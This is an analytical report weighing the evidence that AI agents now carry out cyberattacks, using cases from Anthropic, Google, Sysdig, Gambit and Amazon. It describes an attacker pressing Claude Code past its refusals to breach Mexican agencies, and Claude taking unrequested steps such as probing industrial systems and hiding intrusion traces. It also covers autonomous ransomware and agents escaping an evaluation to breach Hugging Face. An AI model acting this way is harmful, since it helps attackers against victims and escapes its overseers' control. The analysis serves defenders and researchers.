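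In the year before Check Point published its report, most of the 832 attackers in Anthropic's sample used Claude mainly to prepare for attacks. Of the 832, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise malicious code or files. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Lateral movement, privilege escalation (gaining higher access rights), data theft and destructive actions together made up 8.7% of the observations. Although 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, which is an AI agent, most of them still used it mainly for preparation.

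Attackers shifted somewhat towards using Claude for work after they had broken in. Between the first and second halves of the year, uses of Claude to find accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, and uses to automate data theft rose by 6.2%. Uses to develop attack tools and other capabilities fell by 12%, and uses for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and say the overall preference for the early stages was stable through the year. These numbers fit a slow change in how attackers use AI much better than they fit Check Point's claim that attackers have crossed a threshold.

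Anthropic's headline result is that the proportion of attackers with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The company scored each attacker from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential harm.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The selection of accounts also makes the increase harder to interpret, because Anthropic had banned more than these 832 and chose the ones with enough detail to analyse. If its investigators recorded more detail later in the year, the later accounts could look more dangerous for that reason alone. The sample also can't support the paper's first key finding, that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because it includes only some of the accounts banned by one company.

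Attackers who used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with the score (0.27). The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, although its list of techniques was unremarkable.

All 13,873 observations fitted existing entries in ATT&CK. But the catalogue has a gap on AI-directed attacks, so Guru and colleagues propose categories that cut across the existing ones, for behaviour such as picking targets or changing course mid-attack. Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

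The gap is real but understandable. The catalogue describes what attackers do, and a command to copy a file is the same whether a person or an AI chose it. An investigator who has evidence only from the victim's computers might be unable to apply the new categories even if MITRE adopted them. AI companies could apply them easily, but the public would then depend on those companies for the counts.

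### The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published cases of misuse it had stopped since the previous December. The company warned that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases it had found. Five of the cyber cases show how widely attackers had adopted this way of working in the months after the espionage campaign.

| Attacker | Reach | Work that AI did largely unsupervised |
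|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted | Rebuilding malware that security products had detected, renewing stolen access |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider | Nearly all the work in that theft |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | About 50 organisations targeted | Searching for vulnerabilities, collecting public documents |
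| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Testing websites and exploiting the flaws it found |
| French-speaking hacktivist, working alone | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered | Reconnaissance, exploitation and theft |

The ShinyHunters case comes closest to Check Point's description of AI running the operation. After breaching the software provider, the attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that people in such thefts often set a general goal and let the AI work out the rest, and may not understand the victim's systems themselves. The lone hacktivist got into a third of the chosen targets, while the well-resourced espionage group of 2025 got into only a handful out of 30.

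The Changsha group had 13 agents that ran on a schedule with no human involved. They gathered material that anyone could read, such as US military contract notices, which is a kind of autonomous espionage but involves no break-in. The group's agents also searched security products for vulnerabilities around the clock to prepare for intrusions. People were more involved in the intrusions themselves, and they concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China.

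The degree of human involvement could vary within a single operation. In the Russian case, agents modified and rebuilt malware until security products no longer detected it, but a person chose each target. In the criminal cases, people also decided how to make money from the results.

Anthropic also distinguishes how autonomous an attack is from how much harm it does. A human directed every step of several of the most serious compromises in the report, so a count of highly autonomous attacks, which no one has, would be a poor guide to damage.

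The company is less convincing when it writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases show that a few people can now do work that once needed a team, but they are weaker evidence that the work takes less skill. Two members of the Changsha group were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. The hacktivist is a better example because this person apparently relied on Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented vulnerability, but Anthropic doesn't establish how much they knew beforehand.

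This time Anthropic went some way towards answering criticism of its evidence by publishing indicators of compromise, including network addresses, for several of the cases. The Russian case also has outside support. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting linking the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group the US government has connected to Russia's SVR foreign intelligence service. In July, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had described how these attackers used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware. Such reports can confirm that an attack happened, but only Anthropic's records show what Claude did in it.

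All the cyber cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models and points to the safeguards on them. If the safeguards work as described, these cases show what attackers could do with models less capable than the best available in 2026.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI, by contrast, reported in October 2025 that it saw attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). After 20 months of reports and more than 40 disrupted networks, it had not seen them gain new offensive capabilities from its models. Anthropic published the espionage case a month later.

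OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, contains case studies of scams and covert influence campaigns, and one of "virtual targeting". In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that produced social media comments and cartoons. One group complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Neither group broke into any computer systems or attracted much of an audience. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that in August the company banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, which used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments.

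Anthropic's September report also contains fraud and influence operations, and OpenAI counts "malicious cyber activity" among the abuses it has stopped. Both companies publish selected case studies, so the difference between their reports may come from what their investigators looked for or chose to write up. It doesn't show that attackers use Claude for break-ins and ChatGPT for scams. Still, the best-known evidence from account records for AI-run intrusions comes very largely from Anthropic.

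## What attackers' own servers revealed

Attackers usually work from servers they rent or have taken over, and they keep their tools, notes and stolen files there. If an attacker leaves a server open to the internet, investigators can copy these files, sometimes along with logs of the attacker's sessions with an AI agent. A session log records what the person typed and which commands the agent then executed, so it is the most direct evidence of which steps the person took and which the AI took. It can also cover an attack that used models from several companies, none of which could see the whole attack.

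Investigators find only the careless attackers this way. People who rely on AI because they lack skill may be more likely to leave a server open, so these finds may overstate how much attackers in general depend on AI. They could also understate it if careful attackers, whose servers are not found, have more automated systems.

The files can also be incomplete, because an attacker may have deleted some or done part of the work on another machine. They can also be wrong. Claude reported passwords that didn't work during the espionage campaign Anthropic uncovered, so an AI-written note that a system was breached doesn't prove that it was.

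### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

The cybersecurity company Gambit Security came across the breach while testing new ways to hunt for attackers, according to VentureBeat. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online. Gambit announced the breach on 24 February 2026 and published a technical report on 10 April.

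SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), another security company's detailed summary of the technical report, dates the first preparations to November 2025. Before touching any live system, the attacker set up a project for Claude Code, wrote instructions and approved certain command patterns. The attack ran from late December to mid-February.

Claude Code did the hands-on work of writing and correcting exploits, mapping networks and gaining higher access rights. It refused to help at first, but about 40 minutes later the attacker was running code on a live server at the federal tax authority. At one point Claude edited a script eight times in seven minutes, once after each failure.

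The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse technical information from 305 of the tax authority's servers. A program collected the information and sent it to the model, which turned it into 2,597 reports. The attacker then used the reports to give Claude new tasks. GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to have acted as an agent, since the program gave it the material and it didn't decide what happened next. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, says in its analysis *AI in the Breach* that Claude wrote all of the program's roughly 17,000 lines.

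By the end, the attacker could look up taxpayers' details in the authority's live systems and had built a service that forged tax certificates from the real data. SOCRadar lists what the attacker obtained from each organisation.

| Organisation | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
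| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owner records |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records |
| State of Jalisco | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 bidder records |
| State of Tamaulipas | Access to the central directory of user accounts |
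| Mexico City health department | Access to an email server |

The taxpayer records outnumber Mexico's inhabitants, of whom there are about 130 million, so they presumably include companies, dead people and duplicates. Some accounts also don't clearly distinguish the data the attacker copied from the data the attacker could have copied. Gambit's researchers found that the attacker copied 13,800 records from the electoral institute, but estimated that the attacker could have copied tens of millions.

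### Denials and discrepancies

The Mexican authorities did not confirm the breach when it became public. The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government denied that its systems had been breached and said the attack had affected only federal networks, which is hard to reconcile with the federal tax authority's answer. The national digital agency declined to comment. Officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) notes that it isn't clear whether they meant this one.

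These denials are weak evidence. They came in February, six weeks before Gambit published its technical evidence. An attacker who uses stolen passwords can look like an employee in an access log, and one with administrator rights can often alter the log. Jalisco's denial is especially hard to reconcile with the recovered files, which describe control over 37 of the state's 38 database servers.

Anthropic's response is better evidence because the company has its own records. Its representative told reporters that the attacker kept probing Claude until it cooperated, and that Claude still refused some demands after the campaign was under way. Anthropic therefore agrees that the sessions took place and that Claude helped. Its records could not establish how much data left the agencies.

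Gambit Security's own figures are not entirely consistent either. *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), its February announcement, listed "295 civil records", but its April figure for the Mexico City registry alone is about 220 million. The February figure is probably missing the word "million", but even with that correction the two don't match.

The February post also blames "a small group of individuals", whereas the technical report describes a single attacker. Journalists have repeated both versions. The number of people involved matters for any claim about minimal human help. The session logs may not settle the question, because they record what was typed but not how many people took part.

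### What 1,088 instructions amount to

Unusually, the recovered logs include a count of the attacker's instructions, which can be used to calculate how often a person stepped in.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per instruction | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | 4.9 |
| Instructions per session | 1,088 ÷ 34 | 32 |
| Commands per session | 5,317 ÷ 34 | 156 |
| Instructions per agency | 1,088 ÷ 9 | 121 |

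On average, the agent executed about five commands before the attacker typed another instruction. The attacker stayed involved, typing about 22 instructions a day over roughly seven weeks, in sessions that must have resembled long conversations.

"Minimal" is easier to defend as a description of how much time the attacker spent. If reading each result and typing the next instruction took one minute, the attacker worked for about 18 hours. If it took five minutes, the total was about 91 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Either would be very little time for breaking into nine government bodies, so Gambit's claim that AI let one person do a team's work looks reasonable.

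"Minimal" is much harder to defend as a description of human direction. If only one instruction in 20 contained a consequential decision and the rest told Claude to carry on or fix an error, the attacker would still have made about 54 such decisions, or six per agency. Anthropic estimated four to six per target for the espionage campaign, which it did not regard as fully autonomous. The true proportion could be much higher than one in 20.

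An average also doesn't show how the commands were distributed across instructions. The attacker may have typed hundreds of instructions that led to one command each and a few that each led to a hundred in a row. Those two kinds of work would rank quite differently on a scale of autonomy, but the totals don't distinguish between them.

The count probably leaves out some of the human work. A passage of the technical report in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* describes the 34 sessions as taking place on "live victim infrastructure", so the count may exclude the preparations in November. Claude Code also accounted for only about 75% of the commands executed remotely on the victims' computers. If its 5,317 commands are that 75%, about 1,770 others came from elsewhere, perhaps from scripts or the attacker's own typing. If the attacker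 typed all of them, the AI executed fewer than two commands for every human action.

In other respects, the ratio of 4.9 understates the AI's share of the work. It leaves out the 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1, which didn't each need a separate instruction. Claude's refusals also inflated the human share. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, said Claude resisted certain requests throughout the campaign and asked for evidence of authorisation, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Some of the 1,088 instructions must therefore have been attempts to overcome Claude's objections. The same attacker might have needed far fewer with a model that never refused, so the ratio partly reflects Anthropic's safeguards as well as Claude's ability to work alone.

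Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) gives all three totals for the case and calls Claude Code an "interactive exploitation assistant", which fits an agent whose user prompted it every five commands. Check Point's blog post about the digest goes further and calls AI "the operational core of the attack". That description is fair if it means that AI executed most of the commands, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI was in charge.

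### What Claude chose by itself

The attack on the Monterrey water utility is the best evidence that Claude made an important choice the attacker had not asked for, which totals can't show. Gambit asked Dragos to help investigate this attack, and Dragos examined more than 350 recovered files.

The attacker had told Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that linked this network to the industrial equipment, worked out what the server was for and judged it a valuable target. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had previously intended to reach industrial systems or knew much about them. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, then made a large automated attempt to guess the server's password.

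AI had identified an opportunity that the attacker might have missed, but the attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial equipment. SOCRadar attributes the utility's resistance more generally to two ordinary precautions, keeping software up to date and handling passwords carefully.

Dragos' evidence is limited because most of the files it examined were scripts, which show what Claude built more clearly than what the attacker asked for. A vague instruction such as "find the most valuable systems" would steer Claude while still leaving it some choice. Even so, spotting an industrial system in an unfamiliar network within hours goes well beyond executing a list of commands.

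In a different case, at the Mexico City civil registry, Claude gained full control of a server and then took several steps that no one had requested in that session, including collecting stored password data and hiding signs of the intrusion. Check Point Research says these steps were consistent with long notes on attack methods that the attacker had supplied earlier. Such notes add no more to the count of 1,088 than a single "continue" does, and possibly nothing, although they influenced every later session.

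The attacker and Claude seem to have shared the choice of targets. VentureBeat reports that the attacker repeatedly asked Claude where else to find government identity data and which other systems to attack. So the attacker set the aim and presumably decided which of Claude's suggestions to follow.

Outside specialists mostly think AI sped up the attack rather than changing what was possible. SOCRadar warns against treating the breach as "a story about AI replacing traditional hacking". Portnox, which sells network access controls, argues from Gambit's report that AI made the attacker faster but didn't enable anything previously impossible. Dragos also found no new techniques. It added that, despite public fears, its investigations had not found attackers able to disrupt industrial infrastructure through autonomous AI.

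Accounts of the attacker's skill differ. Portnox describes a skilled attacker, while SOCRadar points to the attacker's requests for explanations of unfamiliar systems, and Dragos saw no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. All three could be true of the same person. A competent intruder who knows nothing about water utilities can now get that knowledge from a model during an attack, which is a change even though the techniques are old.

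### The FortiGate campaign

While the attacker in Mexico was still at work, someone else used AI to break into networks around the world. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes intrusions into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and its settings can contain passwords that work elsewhere in the network. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server. The files included AI-written attack plans, victims' settings and the source code of the attacker's tools.

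The attacker spoke Russian and was probably after money. Amazon thinks it was one person or a very small group, with low to medium technical ability. The attacker got into the firewalls by trying common passwords on a large scale. This worked without any flaw in the firewalls because their login pages faced the internet and had weak passwords with no second check. The attacker then used details from the firewalls' settings to enter the networks behind them, and in several organisations stole the complete database of user credentials.

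The human attacker did more of the work here than in the Mexican breach. The attacker used at least two commercial models, one mainly to write tools and plan attacks, and the other for advice on getting further into a particular network. Once, the attacker submitted a full map of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. Amazon says the attacker used AI to plan, program, suggest commands and write reports, but was largely responsible for carrying out the plans and dealing with failures.

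The plans contained accurate commands, expected success rates and time estimates, but they were of little use when a network differed from what the AI had assumed. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because the target had installed its patches, had closed the necessary connections or ran a version without the flaw. The attacker couldn't repair exploits that didn't work or come up with another approach. For one victim, the final assessment was that the important systems were "well-protected". The attacker generally gave up on such networks and looked for easier ones.

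These failures are among the most useful evidence from any of the servers, since published cases are mostly successes. They suggest that AI greatly increased the number of organisations this attacker could try to breach, but did much less to deepen each intrusion. AWS calls AI a "force multiplier" in this case, the phrase Check Point considered out of date by July.

Comparing the FortiGate attack with the one in Mexico also suggests what an agent adds. In Mexico, Claude Code ran a script, saw the error and changed the script, and did this eight times in seven minutes. The FortiGate attacker often had to make sense of an error before a model could help, and was bad at that. The victims' defences also differed, so the comparison can't prove that the agent made the difference, but it fits Amazon's description of an attacker who got stuck at the points where Claude Code kept going.

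An independent researcher who writes the security blog Cyber and Ramen examined the same campaign and found that AI was more closely integrated into it than Amazon's account suggests. According to CyberInsider, the attacker had written a program called ARXON that sent information from victims' networks to the models DeepSeek and Claude and returned attack plans and lists of priorities during an intrusion. A second program connected to many stolen accounts at once and scanned the networks behind them. Its logs covered more than 2,500 potential targets in over 100 countries, according to Assured (2026).

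The two accounts are compatible. ARXON automated the flow of information to and from the models, which would have saved the attacker a good deal of copying and pasting, but someone or something still had to carry out the plans it returned. The larger number of countries in the logs is also consistent with Amazon's figure of 55, because the logs' number covers organisations the attacker considered, while Amazon's covers firewalls the attacker entered.

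### Bissa Scanner

Bissa Scanner shows that an attack can be huge and highly automated even when AI plays only an indirect part. Investigators found the operation, which had been running since September 2025, on another exposed server and published the case in April 2026. An ordinary program checked millions of websites for a known vulnerability, broke into the vulnerable ones and copied the files where developers keep passwords and access keys. The investigators confirmed more than 900 compromises.

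The attacker used Claude Code to read the program's code, find faults and improve how it collected data. A second agent, OpenClaw, ran a Claude model and sent alerts about promising finds through the messaging service Telegram. AI also helped rank the victims by value. Check Point Research places AI one step back from the exploitation because the scanner did the breaking in.

Check Point Research overlooks this distinction in the digest's general conclusions. It writes that AI now operates "as an attack component, not just as a development aid", and offers Bissa as the example at mass scale. But debugging a program is development work, and the mass scale came from the scanner. Attackers have used automatic scanners for decades, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how much AI did. The use of AI to rank victims better supports Check Point's view, because the ranking affects which intrusions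 the attacker pursues.

Bissa's files show more about what attackers want. They included a search for keys to AI services, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Anything an attacker does with a stolen key appears under the victim's name. If the use of stolen keys becomes common, AI companies' account records will become less reliable for identifying attackers.

### exploit_agent

These attackers all still involved people in the intrusion, but on 16 November 2026 Google reported that another attacker had removed them. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly review by the company's Threat Intelligence Group, describes a system that analysts found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent.

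exploit_agent took advantage of the time between a patch's release and its installation. Comparing a program before and after a patch can reveal the flaw that the patch fixed, and organisations that have not installed it remain vulnerable. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that exploit_agent monitored popular web software and made this comparison whenever a patch came out. It then worked out the likely flaw, drafted an exploit and launched it without waiting for approval. Several AI agents shared the work, using both leading commercial models and models running on the attacker's own hardware.

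The server also held data stolen from victims, mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. It contained scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing hidden access to web servers. One script removed hidden access left by rival attackers. Otto reports that Google inferred from Russian comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a state.

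According to Otto, Google's analysts had never before seen attackers automate both the search for vulnerabilities and their exploitation, with no person taking part. AI agents had already breached Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them, but that was an accident. Someone had built exploit_agent to break into other people's computers and had deliberately left out any step for human approval.

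The headlines went further than the evidence from the server. Otto's calls the intrusion the first fully automated AI cyberattack, and his article says no human was involved at any stage. After finding and exploiting a flaw, an attacker still has to explore the network, gain further access and find something worth stealing. The scripts on the server could do some of this, but their presence doesn't show whether exploit_agent or a person started them. It is also unclear whether the stolen data came from the automated attacks or from others that the same attacker carried out by hand.

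Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) overstates the AI's independence in its title. Someone had to install the system and give it access to the models. A Russian comment in its configuration file says to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like a chatbot advising the person it was writing code for, so AI may have helped to build exploit_agent as well, though a human programmer could also have written it. The apparent interest in French websites suggests that a person also chose the targets, or at least limited them. Someone would also have to decide what to do with the stolen data.

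exploit_agent therefore meets the definition of end-to-end autonomy if the result is entry into a vulnerable website. The public evidence does not show that it does so if the result is a completed theft or extortion. This is still a real advance on the Mexican breach, where a person typed something after every five commands. A system that acts on each new patch by itself can attack while its owner is asleep, and the owner doesn't need to know that the patch exists.

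*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Exploits drafted by AI may not work. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Google judged most of them to be non-functional and probably AI-generated. If exploit_agent had a similar success rate, it would have launched many failed attacks for each successful one.

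Otto, Riley and Matthews all rely on Google's analysis of the server rather than a second examination. For the Mexican breach, by contrast, Dragos examined some of the files and Anthropic commented from its own records. Google's analysts are well placed to investigate such a system, and their finding is plausible given what agents could do by late 2026, but it rests on one company's interpretation of one server.

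Google found less complete automation elsewhere. An intruder at an American aerospace organisation used CAIRN, a freely available system in which several AI agents work together. Another attacker adapted a similar tool, PentAGI, and used it to scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Both systems came from authorised security testing, and according to Riley they automated separate steps of the attacks. Google also noted that agents running without restrictions leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

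### Google's changing account

Google's statements about autonomy changed considerably within a year. In late 2025, Google called malware that consulted a language model while running "still nascent", though a significant step towards more autonomous malware. In February 2026, it wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in using agents to help develop malware and tools. By 11 May, another edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a transition to the "industrial-scale application" of AI models. That phrase describes how much attackers used AI, and an attacker can use AI on that scale while directing every step.

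In September, Google reported a campaign that came much closer to running by itself. A criminal took over an organisation's cloud computers and ran several AI agents on them. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple instruction and a set of written playbooks to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro. But Google said in the same edition, Riley reports, that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

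Two months after Check Point announced that AI had crossed into the live attack chain, one of the best-informed observers in the field had still not seen an attack without people. This doesn't refute Check Point, which claimed only that human direction was minimal. But it does mean that, apart from the accident at Hugging Face, nobody had yet publicly documented the fully autonomous attacks that more dramatic readings of the July report suggest.

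Then, in November, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short post that also promotes its AI Threat Defense product. One server is weak evidence for a new era, particularly when attackers in the other cases in the same review automated only parts of their work. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, was more restrained, telling Newsweek that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale".

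Google's September statement that no such system existed was based on what its analysts had seen, and they couldn't see exploit_agent until they found the server. The system may already have been running at the time, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that attackers made a major advance between September and November.

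## What victims' systems and internet sensors recorded

A victim's computers don't record the attacker's session with an AI agent, only what reaches them, such as connections, commands and files, each with a time. Security companies gather similar records from honeypots, which are decoy systems set up so that researchers can watch attackers break in. These records can reveal attackers who run a private model and keep their servers closed. AI companies and people who hunt for attackers' open servers would both miss them. But investigators have to infer whether the commands came from a person, a script or an AI agent. They may also notice agents more easily than they notice careful human attackers, because agents leave what Otto calls "noisy forensic traces".

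### Telling an agent from a script or a person

An agent can send a new command every few seconds for hours, and when one fails, it can read the error message and adjust the next. Language models also tend to add explanatory comments to their code, even code that will run only once. An agent may try several different approaches to a goal and drop the ones that fail. Investigators look for all of these signs, but scripts and people can leave them too.

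| Sign | How a script could leave it | How a person could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pace | Scripts can run faster than any agent | By pasting in commands prepared earlier |
| Recovery from errors | If its author foresaw the error | By reading the message, usually more slowly |
| Explanatory comments | If a model wrote the script beforehand | By running code that a chatbot wrote |
| Varied attempts at one goal | By working through a fixed list | By trying one idea after another |

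The signs are stronger evidence in combination. A script responds quickly but only to situations its author anticipated, while a person can handle unexpected situations but needs time to read, think and type. An accurate response within seconds to something a script's author could not have anticipated is therefore hard to explain without a language model. A honeypot's owner can create such a situation deliberately, for example by planting text that matters only to a reader who understands it.

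A person working with a chatbot is harder to rule out, because the model supplies the speed and the comments while the person decides what to run. Sysdig, a cloud security company, argues that such a person leaves "noticeable breaks" in the timeline, whereas an agent doesn't pause. Hundreds of steps at a steady pace suggest nobody approved each one. But a break doesn't prove a person was thinking, since an agent may have been waiting for a slow scan or its next scheduled run.

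Victims' systems and internet sensors don't record what the attacker told the agent at the start, or whether someone was watching and chose not to step in. Investigators can use these records to show that nobody was approving every step, but they can hardly tell whether the agent was supervised or running entirely alone.

These records are also a poor guide to intent. Elastic, which makes security software, connects July's accidental breach of Hugging Face with AI agents' escape from an OpenAI evaluation. The only customer content the agents reached was a set of solutions to hacking exercises. A criminal's agents might have left much the same traces, so it would have been difficult to recognise the breach as an accident without knowing about the evaluation.

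### Sysdig's database case

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes the database theft that Check Point cites. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, calls it the first agent-driven intrusion the company has captured.

On 10 May 2026 an attacker used a known vulnerability to enter a server running marimo, a programming tool for data analysis. The attacker found cloud access keys there, used them to fetch another key, and used that key to enter an internal gateway server. From the gateway, the attacker copied the contents of a database. The work on the gateway took 113 seconds.

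Clark finds four signs of an agent, nearly all of them in those 113 seconds. The attacker asked for specific tables in a database that nothing on the gateway identified, apparently guessing what kind of application it belonged to. One block of commands opened with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." The commands split up and shortened their output, which is more useful to a program reading the results than to a person. The attacker also took keys and passwords from earlier results and used them within about 20 seconds.

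Some of this evidence is weaker than Clark suggests. The attacker had listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so may have read that table's name instead of guessing it. Clark also argues that a person could not have left the Chinese note while sending commands at "sub-second cadence" from six internet addresses. But the five commands whose times Clark gives came 8 to 22 seconds apart, and the addresses changed because the attacker used a relay service that spreads traffic over many of them. A person pasting commands from a chatbot could have left the note, and would also have wanted results short enough to paste back. But that person would have had to be very quick, so an agent is still the best explanation for the work on the gateway.

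The evidence that an agent carried out the rest of the attack is much weaker. Clark says the attack took under an hour, but the timeline in the same article runs for almost 69 minutes. It includes a 48-minute break between the end of the work on the first server and the first use of the stolen keys. By Sysdig's own test, a break like that points to a person. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the keys from one set of tools to another, but gives the length of the break as four minutes rather than 48. Without the break, the attack took about 21 minutes, of which roughly 15 were on the first server.

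In Security magazine, Alger (2026) writes that AI drove the entire attack. Clark makes that claim only about what happened after the initial break-in. Sysdig doesn't identify the attacker, and its records can't show what instructions the agent had, whether a person picked this victim, or what happened to the data.

Clark's conclusion is more modest than the headlines: "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." In Clark's view, AI mainly reduces the work an attack takes. A programmer has to adapt a script to each new kind of target, whereas an agent can adapt as it goes.

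### The JADEPUFFER ransomware

Sysdig's *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July, describes what the company considers the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker. The case isn't among the five intrusions in Check Point's report, which came out 12 days later.

The agent used a known vulnerability to enter a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It collected passwords and keys and looked for other systems it could reach. It then attacked a second server, which held an organisation's databases and the settings for its software services. The agent encrypted 1,342 of these settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

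The agent's responses to failure are the best evidence that no person was directing each step. It created an administrator account for itself and then couldn't log in. Within 31 seconds it had tested possible causes and sent a new program that deleted the account and recreated it correctly, and the next login worked. Later, when a link between two databases blocked a deletion, the agent's next program dealt with that obstacle. A script could have done this only if its author had foreseen both problems, and a person without AI could hardly have written the first correction so quickly.

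Sysdig captured more than 600 programs that the agent had sent. Many contained comments on why the agent was taking a step or which databases were most valuable. These comments show that a model wrote the code, but a person could have asked a chatbot for it.

The agent also read a text on the target and did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. It did this again in sessions weeks apart. Clark doesn't say what the text was but calls it "planted", which suggests that the Langflow server was a honeypot. A simple scanner couldn't have understood the text, though a person could have. Together with the 31-second correction, this is strong evidence that a model was reading the results and choosing the next step.

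The evidence that the agent carried out the whole attack on its own is weaker. It logged in to the second server with a valid administrator password, and Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. Clark calls this server the "intended target". If the attacker supplied the password, a person had already done one of the harder parts of the break-in, and had probably chosen the victim before the agent began.

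The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation. The address also belongs to a real wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin. A model might have repeated the address from its training data, or the attacker might own the wallet. If the model did repeat it by mistake, nobody who wanted the ransom had checked the note. Clark lists the address as a fourth line of evidence for an AI-driven attack, but also says that Sysdig can't tell which explanation is right, so the address is weak evidence.

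Clark also believes the victim could never recover the encrypted settings, even by paying, because the agent displayed the key once and didn't store or send it. But the key may survive in a log on the attacker's side. The agent corrected errors in its programs, so it evidently received their output. It also claimed to have copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had.

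WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* notes that most of what is known about the attack comes from Sysdig. Clark told CyberScoop that the model's own decisions drove the attack "rather than a human at the keyboard". McCann (2026), in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, is more careful and limits the agent's role to the "technical, end-to-end execution". A person may still have chosen the target and hoped to collect the ransom.

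Later in July the same attacker used ransomware designed to destroy AI models and their training data. Sysdig had used the name JADEPUFFER for an attacker whose capabilities come from an AI agent, but the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) calls JADEPUFFER itself "an autonomous AI agent". Readers of the summary could easily conclude that there is no human attacker.

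### Google's six-hour case

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced the six-hour credential theft that Google reported in September to an attacker who was probably after money. The attacker's AI agents ran on a victim's cloud systems, so their traffic came from the victim's internet addresses and looked legitimate, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

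The agents used the first victim mainly as a base for attacking others. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that they scanned for vulnerabilities and collected thousands of login details belonging to third parties. They switched between internet addresses and fixed technical problems without a person's help. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026, so it happened before Check Point published its report.

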